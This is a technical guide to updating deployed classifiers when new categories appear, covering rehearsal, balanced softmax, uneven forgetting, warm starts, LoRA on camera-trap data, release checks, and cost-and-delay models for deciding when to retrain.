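Rehearsal often leaves the classes very unequal in size. If the training set has 3,000 hyenas and 300 wild dogs, the model learns to prefer "hyena" when it is uncertain. The operator can sample the classes equally or change the loss. Balanced softmax does the latter by multiplying each class's term by its number of training examples, n:

loss = −log [ n_y exp(z_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(z_c) ]

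During training, the counts give hyenas a tenfold advantage, so the network has to learn a higher wild dog score to compensate. The operator drops the counts when using the model, so a photograph that ordinary training would score as 60% hyena and 40% wild dog is scored as about 87% wild dog.

This method needs only the class counts, but it can increase total errors. If wild dogs really are a tenth as common as hyenas, most photographs like that one show hyenas, and the rebalanced model mislabels more of them. The method suits an operator who cares equally about every class. An operator who cares about overall accuracy can multiply the probabilities by the current class proportions, as in the label-shift correction.

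Balancing old and new data also makes little difference in some settings. Verwimp and colleagues had all the old data available, and when they put equal numbers of old and new examples in each batch, they got almost the same result as with the natural 70/30 mix.

### Forgetting varies between classes

Average accuracy can hide severe losses in individual classes, even if each has the same number of stored examples. Tamajo and colleagues measured these losses over 1,200 updates to image classifiers, using CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They kept 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class's examples and gave the old and new data equal weight in training.

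They defined forgetting as the share of its original accuracy that a class had lost, so a class that falls from 80% to 60% has forgetting of 25%. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the most and least forgotten classes averaged 59 percentage points after the first update and 62 after the second. On Tiny ImageNet, it averaged 70 and 71. The differences went beyond a few extreme classes, since the more forgotten half of the classes averaged 25 to 28 points more forgetting than the other half. In 12% of the updates, the least forgotten class had become slightly more accurate than when the model first learned it.

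Those updates were larger than most operators would make. The first one added at least as many classes as the model already had, so adding one class to ten should usually cause less forgetting, though it could be just as uneven across classes. In the invented classifier, a fall of 1.6 points on the known classes means about 160 more errors a week. If the ten classes are equally common and all the extra errors are in one of them, that class's accuracy falls from 95% to about 79%.

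To explain why some classes are forgotten more than others, Tamajo and colleagues compared the gradient from each class's stored examples with the gradient from all its original examples. When the two differ, rehearsal pushes the final layer in a somewhat wrong direction for that class. On CIFAR-100, the size of this difference predicted the ranking of classes by forgetting well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match). On Tiny ImageNet, the correlation was 0.63 after the first update and lower after the next. Direct interference from the new classes' gradients was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100.

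The better measure needs all the original data, so an operator who has kept only a sample can't calculate it. A simpler warning sign is the average score the old model gives each old class on examples of the new category. Tamajo and colleagues found that this score predicted forgetting moderately well after one update, but its correlation with forgetting was only 0.25 after another on Tiny ImageNet. It is probably good enough for choosing which classes get extra rehearsal examples, but it can't replace testing each class.

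### A staged update with five examples per old rule

The smallest rehearsal set here comes from content moderation. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BabelGuard-7B, a policy-reading model that checks text against safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. They held out a random 10% of the rules from the first stage of training, then trained the model on the held-out rules mixed with about five examples for each old rule.

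The table gives F1 scores with the relevant rule included in the input.

| Type of text | Added rules, before the update | Added rules, after | Old rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Disguised requests | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AI responses | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The update clearly helped with the added rules, and the model ended up equally good at old and new ones. But Zhao and colleagues didn't score the model on the old rules before the update, so the amount of forgetting is unknown, though the equal scores make severe forgetting unlikely.

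Five examples per class may not be enough for an ordinary classifier. BabelGuard still answered only "safe" or "unsafe" after the new rules were added, so it didn't need a new output that it might wrongly predict in place of the old ones. The model also reads the rule each time, which Zhao and colleagues suggest reduces how much it has to memorise. The added rules came from the same regulations as the old ones.

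### Starting from the old weights or from scratch

If the operator has all the old data, full retraining avoids most forgetting. Training can start from random weights or from the old model's weights (a warm start). Compared with random weights, a warm start often either saves no time or produces a less accurate model.

Verwimp and colleagues trained a network on 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes, then on all 100, using all the old and new data. This warm-started network took longer to converge than one trained from scratch and ended up less accurate. A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning, an effect called loss of plasticity. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports a similar problem even without new classes, when a network trains on half of a dataset and then on all of it.

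A remedy called shrink and perturb scales down the old weights and adds a little random noise:

starting weights = 0.4 × old weights + 0.001 × random weights

This may help partly because it makes the network less certain. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 5 units higher, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. The gradient on its score is only −0.007. If shrinking the final layer's weights reduces the difference to 2, the probability falls to 88% and the gradient grows to −0.12, so the example has much more influence on training. The network keeps some of what it learned because the relative sizes of the old weights stay almost the same.

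With shrink and perturb, the warm start became faster and more accurate than training from scratch. Verwimp and colleagues then combined it with three other changes:

- They penalised weights for moving far from their starting values.
- They sampled the easiest 10% and hardest 10% of old examples a tenth as often, since the model had little left to learn from the easy ones and had never learned the hard ones.
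- They lowered the learning rate over a shorter schedule.

Together, these changes matched the accuracy of training from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computing. In many of the other tests on image datasets, the saving was more than twofold. These figures exclude the computing already used to train the old model.

The operator can save more by replaying only some of the old data. Shepard tested this on a different kind of system, a compressed memory that a language model uses to answer questions about patient records. Each of 13 updates started from the previous version of the memory and added one patient's record.

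| Old data replayed | Accuracy after 13 updates | Cost of the last update, compared with fresh training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | About 7% |
| Half | 51.8% | About 50% |
| All | 52.5% | About 106% |
| Fresh training on everything | 46.4% | 100% |
| Memory never updated | 35.0% | 0% |

Replaying half the data did about as well as replaying all of it. Without replay, 13 updates achieved almost nothing. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the apparent advantage over fresh training may be chance. For the first four updates, the versions with and without replay were also too close to tell apart. An operator who skips replay and sees no harm after one update could therefore still see harm after later ones.

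Many operators start each retraining run from a public pretrained model rather than from random weights. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted DeepFaune, an open camera-trap classifier, to 28 British classes. These included red and grey squirrels, which DeepFaune labels only as "squirrel". Training on about 4,270 cropped images, a tenth of the available set, took about 22 minutes on one graphics card and gave accuracy at new sites similar to that from training on the full set.

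To check whether the finer labels reduced accuracy, Fergus merged them back into DeepFaune's broader ones. The adapted model was then 0.8 points less accurate than the DeepFaune release it started from. Starting from the newer release had raised accuracy on the British classes from 88.8% to 90.6% with no new data. Full retraining lets an operator make that kind of switch, but a chain of incremental updates doesn't, because it keeps building on the old network.

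### When keeping all the labels is not enough

Keeping every old label doesn't guarantee that an update will help. The clearest example is the camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues. Its benchmark, StreamTrap, draws on 17 public datasets and covers 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months. After each monthly period, the researchers could train a model on all the labels collected so far at that site, then test it on the next period. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy across species, so rare and common species counted equally.

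The starting model was BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model that can classify more than 800,000 species by name. Without any training on the site's images, it averaged 84.3% accuracy across the 546 cameras. It scored over 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

The 20 cameras in the comparison mentioned earlier cover this range. The table adds the results of an improved recipe.

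| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning on all past labels | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe on all past labels | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe on labels from every period | 90.4% |

Plain fine-tuning made the model worse at all 20 cameras, and at one of them accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The last row shows what might be possible if the training data covered every period, which an operator can't achieve in practice.

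Changes over time explain only part of the damage. When Jeon and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on labels from every period, the result at 214 of the 546 cameras was still worse than with no training. Another cause was the imbalance between species. At a typical camera, the two most common species made up about 71% of the images, with about 4,500 between them, while the two rarest had about 49.

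Fine-tuning on a camera's recent photographs causes the same kind of forgetting as training only on a new category. Training on photographs of deer lowers the scores of every other species, and a species that the camera hasn't photographed lately has few or no examples to raise its score again. Jeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly lowered the scores of absent and rare species, even when BioCLIP 2 had originally recognised them well. When such a species returned in the next period, the updated model often missed it.

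The mix of species also changed quickly. Jeon and colleagues measured this by adding up the size of the change in each species' share from one period to the next. If deer fall from 80% of images to 50% and foxes rise from 20% to 50%, the total is 0.6. At one camera, the total averaged 0.77.

The improved recipe combines balanced softmax with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how much training can change the network. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

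updated weights = W + B × A

The version of LoRA that Jeon and colleagues used would train 16,000 numbers instead of a million for a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. LoRA and balanced softmax helped substantially only when combined. With labels from every period at 20 cameras, plain fine-tuning scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0% and the two together 90.3%.

With only past labels, the recipe beat the untrained model at 15 of the 20 cameras and did worse at the other five. The largest gains, about 27 points, came at cameras where BioCLIP 2 started near 60%. Four of the five losses came at cameras where it started above 84%. An operator whose model already works well has less to gain from an update and more reason to be cautious about making one.

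Jeon and colleagues tried three further corrections on another 50 cameras, where the recipe alone scored 79.8%:

- Adding a constant to the scores of species that were rare or absent in the latest data raised accuracy to 83.7%.
- Averaging the updated weights with the original ones raised it to 83.2%.
- Choosing the best of all the models trained so far for each new period raised it to 86.1%, partly because conditions in one season can resemble those in an earlier one.

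They chose the settings for all three using labels from the test period, so these results are upper limits. An operator would have to choose them using past data and would probably gain less.

### What StreamTrap can show about new categories

The main StreamTrap experiments use species lists known in advance, so every species has an output from the start, and BioCLIP 2 already encodes some information about its appearance. Jeon and colleagues relaxed this assumption at ten cameras by letting the model choose from all 1,096 labels in the benchmark. In a separate test, they kept the site's own list but included species with fewer than ten images in a period, which the main tests leave out. These species had few or no training images.

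| Average accuracy at ten cameras | Site's own species list | All 1,096 labels | Own list, rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Improved recipe, past labels | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Improved recipe, labels from every period | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

Labels from the site helped far more when the species list was long, because they taught the model which species live there. But learning this can also make the model worse at recognising a species that arrives unexpectedly. The model with the most training had the highest accuracy on the usual species and the lowest once the test included rare ones. Jeon and colleagues suspect that it adapted too closely to common species and lost some of BioCLIP 2's ability to recognise the rest.

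None of these tests adds an output for a new class while the model is in use, but they suggest that routine updates on familiar species can make a broad model worse at recognising the next new species.

### Checks before release

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for approving an update, because gains on the new category can hide losses on the known classes. The operator should compare the two models' accuracy on each class and count the items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

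Suppose the operator runs both models on a random sample of 5,000 items, about 4,900 of which belong to known classes. The results on those items might look like this.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 4,557 | 98 |
| **Old model wrong** | 98 | 147 |

Both models are 95% accurate, but the new one makes 98 mistakes that the old one didn't. At 9,800 known items a week, that means 196 new errors, some of which may affect people or systems that relied on the old answers. Such losses can occur even when a model clearly improves. When Shepard trained one of the compressed memories, it gained 195 correct answers out of 1,000 but lost 90 it had previously got right.

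Testing both models on the same items also makes the comparison more precise. The difference in accuracy depends only on the 196 items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so its margin of error is about 0.6 points. With two separate samples of the same size, the margin would be about 0.9 points. Either margin is small enough to detect a fall of 1.6 points.

Accuracy is harder to measure for individual classes because each has fewer items in the sample. A class that makes up 10% of traffic has about 490 items in the known part of the sample, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, and a fall from 95% to 79% would be obvious. A class that makes up 1% has only about 50 items and a margin of 6 points. For classes that small, the operator needs extra test examples, and can't reuse the rehearsal examples because the new model has trained on them.

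The operator should set the limits before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse whatever the new model gets wrong. For example, the limits might be a loss of at most 3 points for any known class and at most 1 point for an important one.

If an update fails, the pattern of errors often suggests a repair. When many hyenas are labelled as wild dogs, for instance, the rehearsal set needs more hyenas that look like wild dogs. A faster fix is to subtract a constant from the wild dog score. Subtracting 1 means that the model chooses wild dog over hyena only if its original probability for wild dog is at least about 2.7 times its probability for hyena. This corrects some of the mislabelled hyenas but causes the model to miss more wild dogs. The operator should choose the constant on separate labelled data, then repeat the checks on items not used to choose it.

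## Deciding when to retrain: cost and delay

An update can pass every check and still cost more than the errors it prevents. It can also arrive so late that the data have changed again. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put errors and retraining into one sum, which the operator should make as small as possible:

total cost = c × (number of retrainings) + Σₜ e × N × (error rate in period t of the model then in use)

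Here c is the cost of one retraining, including staff time and validation, e is the cost of an error, and N is the number of predictions per period. Dividing the costs by e × N reduces the trade-off to a single number, α = c / (e × N). Suppose the operator of the invented classifier pays $20,000 for a retraining and $10 for each error. With 10,000 items a week, α is 0.2, so one retraining costs as much as getting 20% of a week's items wrong. A new model that lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point recovers the cost of retraining in 20 weeks.

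Regol and colleagues prove a limit that sometimes rules out retraining altogether. The best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between a model and the one trained a period later. With eight periods, an L of 1 percentage point and an α of 0.5, the limit is 0.93, so the operator shouldn't retrain at all. The limit is loose, however. On one artificial dataset, it excluded retraining only when α was above 0.96, although the best schedule in hindsight already had no retrainings at an α of about 0.5.

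### Forecasting models that nobody has trained

The sum requires future error rates, including those of models that don't exist yet. Regol and colleagues' method, UPF, estimates them from how the error rates of earlier models changed over time. The main experiments used 21 past error rates, each measured by running an earlier model on one period's data. A linear regression predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date of use, the gap between the two dates, and a measure of how much the average input has recently changed.

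Suppose past models had an error rate of 10% when new and got 2 points worse each month. The current model is three months old, so its forecast error rates for the next four months are 16%, 18%, 20% and 22%. A model trained now should have error rates of 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%. The monthly differences add up to 24 points, or 0.24, so retraining is worthwhile if α, measured in months, is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3.

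UPF also allows for uncertainty and later retrainings. It estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model, then compares a pessimistic value from each, the 95th percentile, and retrains if retraining has the lower one. It refits the regression as new results come in.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents an earlier method, CARA. It estimates the current model's errors on new inputs from its errors on labelled examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs. It then uses past data to find the best threshold or fixed interval for retraining, and keeps to it. On real data, one version of CARA was about as accurate as retraining whenever a statistical test signalled a change in the data or the error rate (a drift alarm), but it retrained less often.

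Regol and colleagues compared the methods on seven datasets. The table shows four of them. The score combines total cost over a range of values of α, and a lower score is better.

| Dataset | Best drift alarm | Best version of CARA | UPF | Best schedule in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.81 | 2.71 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| Flight delays | 2.64 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.05 | 2.50 |
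| Fake reviews | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's cost was slightly lower on flight delays. UPF's largest gain was on wildlife photographs, but that experiment had only three runs. Regol and colleagues also modified CARA for the comparison. The original counts only the errors that an up-to-date model would have avoided, but they made it count all errors to match their own objective.

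Drift alarms did badly mainly because they don't account for the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, a common alarm called ADWIN triggered one retraining on average whether the cost, α, was 0.1 or 0.9. UPF averaged 2.5 retrainings at the lower cost and 0.1 at the higher one. The best schedule in hindsight averaged 5.6 and 0, so UPF still retrained too rarely at the lower cost.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared six policies on 13 data streams and also found that their ranking depended on the cost of retraining. Retraining at fixed intervals had the best average rank when each retraining cost no more than five errors, but it ranked fifth when each cost the same as 200 errors. Retraining the invented classifier costs the same as 2,000 errors.

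Retraining more selectively can also save money on labels. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, predicted disk and job failures in large computer systems. They retrained only after alarms that need no labels, so they had to label only the batches that triggered an alarm. This cost less than labelling and retraining at fixed intervals and was no less accurate.

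In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) report that retraining only after large shifts in the inputs cut retraining-related costs by about 73% on 1.35 million loans. This policy ranked borrowers by risk slightly less well than yearly retraining did. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same years on which they measured the saving, so an operator choosing thresholds in advance would probably save less.

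### Why past drift doesn't predict a new category

UPF assumes that models will keep ageing roughly as they have before. If every model so far has lost half a point of accuracy a month, the regression forecasts a loss of another half point next month. Its 21 data points contain no sign that a new category is about to lower accuracy by 2 points at once.

The forecast may be slow to change after the category arrives. A category that makes up 2% of traffic moves the average input by only 2% of the distance between the old average and the new items' average, so the measure of input change barely changes. When labels arrive, one or two of more than 20 error rates rise, and a straight-line fit may treat the jump as noise. The regression also predicts that a retrained model will improve on the old one by about the usual amount, but the real gain depends on whether somebody has labelled the new items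 and given the model an output for them.

CARA has a similar weakness. An input that resembles none of the labelled examples adds almost nothing to CARA's estimate of the model's errors, even though a fixed classifier gets every such input wrong.

Forecasts can also get the timing wrong under ordinary drift. On a dataset of game reviews, when retraining was cheap, UPF retrained about as often as the best schedule but at the wrong times, and it did worse than methods that retrained more often. An operator could reasonably use a forecast to set the yearly retraining budget but decide separately whether to retrain when a new category is confirmed.

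A small random sample of labelled current data is more useful for noticing the change. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, argue that much drift is harmless and that operators should retrain only when it does harm. They use a decision tree to find the kinds of input on which the model is often wrong, then check whether those inputs have become more common. One version of their method uses only labels the operator already has, so it can't find kinds of input absent from the old data. The fuller version therefore labels a random sample of each incoming batch.

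### What delays cost a bank

Even when the retraining date is well chosen, the new model is not available immediately. Label delay is the time until an input's true label arrives, and deployment delay is the time until a trained model is approved and in use. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied both at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and quality checks and manual validation then take another 28 days for each new model.

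A model had to accept or refuse each of 1,093,587 transactions from a 5.6-year period. The bank's own model was too sensitive to share, so the researchers built a similar one, trained it on 400,000 transactions and used the rest to simulate 16 ways of scheduling retraining. They scored the results by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits classes of very unequal size. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

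The best schedule scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. Simonetto and colleagues estimate that a difference of 0.01 affects about 3,000 transactions, so the delays affected roughly 1,100. Tuning the model's settings once, before deployment, made a larger difference, about 0.02. But retraining had only a modest effect on this model, and ignoring the delays overstated its benefit by up to 39.86%.

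The choice of training data also mattered. With delays, retraining on the latest 400,000 transactions scored 0.5857 on average, compared with 0.5841 for all the data and 0.5723 for the latest 50,000. *Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics* likewise suggests that a smaller but more recent training set may work better for malware. This approach is riskier for an operator with many classes, because a recent window may leave out rare or seasonal ones.

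Drift alarms were worth using at the bank when it could retrain many times. One alarm led to 32 retrainings and a better score than the best fixed schedule, which used 136. That fixed schedule would produce a new model about every ten days, so with a 28-day approval process, about three models would usually be waiting for approval. When the bank could retrain at most seven times, fixed intervals did best.

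Simonetto and colleagues also used 943 days of Australian electricity data to predict whether the price would rise or fall. With the bank's delays, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model. When they shortened the label delay to 1 day and the deployment delay to 9 days, schedules based on error alarms did better than the original model, but only with 12 or more retrainings. This is probably because electricity price patterns change within weeks, so a model trained on data more than a month old has little advantage over an older one.

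All these tasks have two fixed classes. A retrained model that arrives late may be more useful when a category is missing, because the old model will keep missing every new item until it is replaced. Its usefulness then depends on how long the category lasts. Wild dogs that have settled in a national park will still be there after 38 days, but a malware campaign may be over by then.

### Late labels in malware detection

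Malware analysts may have to wait much longer than ten days for a reliable label. *SEED* (2026), a study of malware detection on a small labelling budget, cites research finding that services that combine the verdicts of many antivirus programs can take weeks to several months to settle on a label. If a wrong label enters the store of examples used for rehearsal, it does lasting damage because every later update trains on it. The SEED system therefore keeps new samples out of the store for a set period, and its developers considered periods of 1, 3 and 11 months.

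Waiting for labels to settle would leave many files from a new malware family misclassified. An operator could use provisional labels to build a prototype, which is easy to delete, and fully retrain the classifier only once the labels have settled.

In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes measured how much undetected malware users face while labels are delayed. They arranged Android apps by date into 250 steps of 500 apps and counted each malicious app once for every step in which the detector missed it, so an app missed for five steps adds five to the total, which they call exposure. An app stops adding to the total if its label arrives and the retrained detector recognises it.

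In a simulation, retraining after drift alarms cut exposure by about half when labels were available immediately. Exposure rose by 50% once labels were delayed by 61 steps for one alarm and 81 for another. With still longer delays, exposure was as high as with no retraining. The simulation treated retraining as instantaneous, so any delay in deploying a retrained model would add to the label delay.

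Part of the delay occurs because files must wait for scarce analysts and sandboxes, the isolated systems in which security companies run suspicious files to see what they do. Botacin and Gomes had a second classifier supply pseudo-labels while files waited, which reduced exposure more when the delay was 21 steps than when it was 71. Alam and colleagues also recommend pseudo-labels when labels arrive late. Neither system can use pseudo-labels to name a new malware family.

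### When an update pays for itself

Once an operator has confirmed a new category, no forecast of ordinary drift is needed to estimate the value of adding it. If nothing else changes,

weeks to repay an update = price / (new items per week × extra recall × cost of a missed item)

In the invented example, the new category brings 200 items a week. Suppose each missed item costs $10, so doing nothing costs $2,000 a week. A quick fix, such as a prototype, costs $750 for the 300 annotated examples and $1,000 for an engineer's time, or $1,750 in total. It catches half of the new items, which saves $1,000 a week, so it pays for itself in 1.75 weeks.

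Full retraining costs $20,000 and reaches 80% recall. Without the quick fix, it saves $1,600 a week and pays for itself in 12.5 weeks. If the quick fix is already running, retraining raises recall only from 50% to 80%. That saves an additional $600 a week, so retraining pays for itself in about 33 weeks.

Neither price includes the $5,000 test sample, which the operator needs in any case. Adding all of it to the price of the quick fix would extend the payback period to just under seven weeks.

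In the next table, how common the category is and the cost of a missed item vary, while the update prices stay the same.

| Share of traffic | Cost of a missed item | Quick fix | Retraining alone | Retraining after the quick fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | 1.75 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 0.2% | $10 | 17.5 weeks | 125 weeks | 333 weeks |
| 2% | $100 | 1.2 days | 9 days | 3.3 weeks |
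| 0.2% | $100 | 1.75 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 33 weeks |

The first and last rows are the same because a category that is ten times rarer but ten times as costly to miss does the same weekly damage. In practice, the rarer category is harder to handle because finding examples costs more. At 0.2% of traffic, the earlier annotation budget rose to about 4,900 items for 300 examples. The quick fix would then cost $5,900 and, at $10 per missed item, take 59 weeks to pay for itself. An operator in that position would do better to start with a handful of examples, which gave FARM most of its accuracy.

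New errors on the known classes reduce the savings. If retraining lowers accuracy on those classes by half a percentage point, it adds 49 errors a week. At $10 each, they reduce its saving from $1,600 a week to $1,110 and lengthen repayment from 12.5 weeks to 18. If the quick fix is already in place, retraining's saving falls from $600 a week to $110, and repayment takes three and a half years. The quick fix can also add errors, up to 98 a week in the earlier prototype example, which would nearly cancel the benefit of the 100 new items it catches.

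Delay affects whether it is better to retrain immediately or start with the quick fix. Suppose the quick fix works from the first day and retraining takes the bank's 38 days. The table shows the total cost of the updates and all the missed new items.

| Response | Total cost over 26 weeks | Total cost over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $52,000 | $104,000 |
| Quick fix only | $27,750 | $53,750 |
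| Retraining only | $39,100 | $49,500 |
| Quick fix, then retraining | $35,400 | $45,800 |

If the category lasts half a year, the operator should use only the quick fix. If it lasts a year, doing both is cheapest, because the quick fix saves about $5,400 while the operator waits for the retrained model. If there were no wait, the quick fix would save nothing, and retraining alone would be $1,750 cheaper than doing both. Adding retraining to the quick fix saves money if the category lasts longer than about 39 weeks.

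An operator rarely knows how long a new category will last, so it is sensible to start with the quick fix, which risks little money and gives the operator a few weeks to see whether the category grows or fades. Retraining is worth more if it also fixes other problems. If ordinary drift has lowered accuracy on the known classes by 1 point and retraining would restore it, the weekly saving rises by $980, and retraining after the quick fix pays for itself in about 13 weeks instead of 33.

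### What to do while waiting

Before any update is ready, the operator can limit the damage by letting the classifier abstain (give no label) on items that a novelty detector flags, or by sending those items to a person. In the annotation example, the detector flags 300 items a week, of which 120 belong to the new category. Reviewing them at $1 each costs $300 and prevents $1,200 of errors. The net saving of $900 a week is almost as much as the quick fix saves, and after two and a half weeks the reviewers will have labelled the 300 examples that the quick fix needs.

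With these figures, each measure saves money only if handling a flagged item costs less than $4, whether that cost is a reviewer's time or the inconvenience of a missing answer. If the new category were ten times rarer, the detector would flag about 195 items a week, and only 12 would be new. The limit would then be about 60 cents, so even the $1 review would lose money.

Abstaining does little harm when nobody needs the answer immediately. A wildlife archive can hold doubtful photographs for a month, but a bank can't hold a payment that long. Waiting can also help identify an item, because similar ones may arrive in the meantime. Simonetto and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Masud and colleagues in which delaying the classification of incoming items helped detect new classes before their true labels were available.

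A temporary rule is faster still if the new items share an obvious feature. In Gorongosa, a rule could have flagged every photograph labelled "hyena" from cameras near the wild dogs' release site for a person to check. Security analysts can block files that contact a particular server. Such rules take minutes to write and anyone can read them, but they catch only the cases their author thought of. They also go out of date, so each should have an expiry date and someone responsible for removing it.

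Keeping the old model is also right when the operator suspects a fault rather than a new category. Sadeghian and colleagues describe how a broken sensor can set off a drift alarm and cause the model to be retrained on corrupted data. Their system alerts a person when it has too few labels to retrain. If it finds corrupted inputs while testing a new model, it restores the old one and usually blocks retraining until 200 inputs in a row look normal.

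Interim measures reduce the value of retraining, as the quick fix does. Suppose human review already catches 60% of the new items, and a retrained model would catch 80% and make the review unnecessary. Retraining would then save $400 a week in errors and $300 in reviewers' time, so it would take about 29 weeks to recover its $20,000 cost.

### How approval rules change the delay

Approval rules affect both which options are available and how long they take. The Luxembourg bank's security policies forbid feeding live data to a model without manual checks, which rules out test-time adaptation however well it performs. If a prototype must go through the same 28-day validation as a new model, it loses most of its value as a stopgap, and the operator must rely on human review and temporary rules for the first month.

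Releasing a model in stages adds more waiting. In Sadeghian and colleagues' system, a retrained model first handles 20% of traffic until 300 of its items have labels, then all traffic until another 600 do. If it does clearly worse than the old model at either stage, the old one returns. The time from the start of the drift to full release is roughly

(label delay + time to collect training examples) + (label delay + first stage) + (label delay + second stage)

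The operator has to wait for labels three times, once to train the classifier and once to judge each of the two stages. With the bank's ten-day label delay, these waits alone add up to 30 days.

These stages can reveal a badly broken model but contain too few examples of a rare category to test it well. At 2% of traffic, the first 300 labelled items would include about six from the new category, and the next 600 about twelve, so the operator still needs the separate test set. Staged release also worsened overall results on 11 of the 13 streams when one retraining was counted as no worse than a single error, mostly because it held back useful updates. The overall results weight all errors equally, so they only slightly reflect the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster.

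Regulatory review can add months to the delay. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats many diagnostic classifiers as medical devices, and a manufacturer normally has to submit a significant change for review before releasing it. For the most common type of submission, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

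Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, manufacturers have also been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the methods for developing and testing them, the results each change must achieve, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

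Such a plan suits routine retraining better than adding new categories. It could cover retraining a skin-cancer classifier on images from newer cameras, because the manufacturer can foresee that need and test for it. But the plan must keep the device within its intended use, and adding a disease that the manufacturer never claimed the device could detect would probably require a new submission. The manufacturer also can't describe a disease that nobody has identified.

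Operators outside medicine can make similar plans, and theirs can cover new categories. They can set limits on lost accuracy and decide in advance how many examples a new category needs, who approves the release and how to restore the old model. In the invented example, cutting approval from 28 days to 7 would be worth $4,800 if retraining is the only response, or $1,800 if the quick fix is already running. A rushed release that lowered accuracy on the known classes by 5 points would cost $4,900 a week, so it is safer to save time by preparing the tests beforehand than by skipping them.
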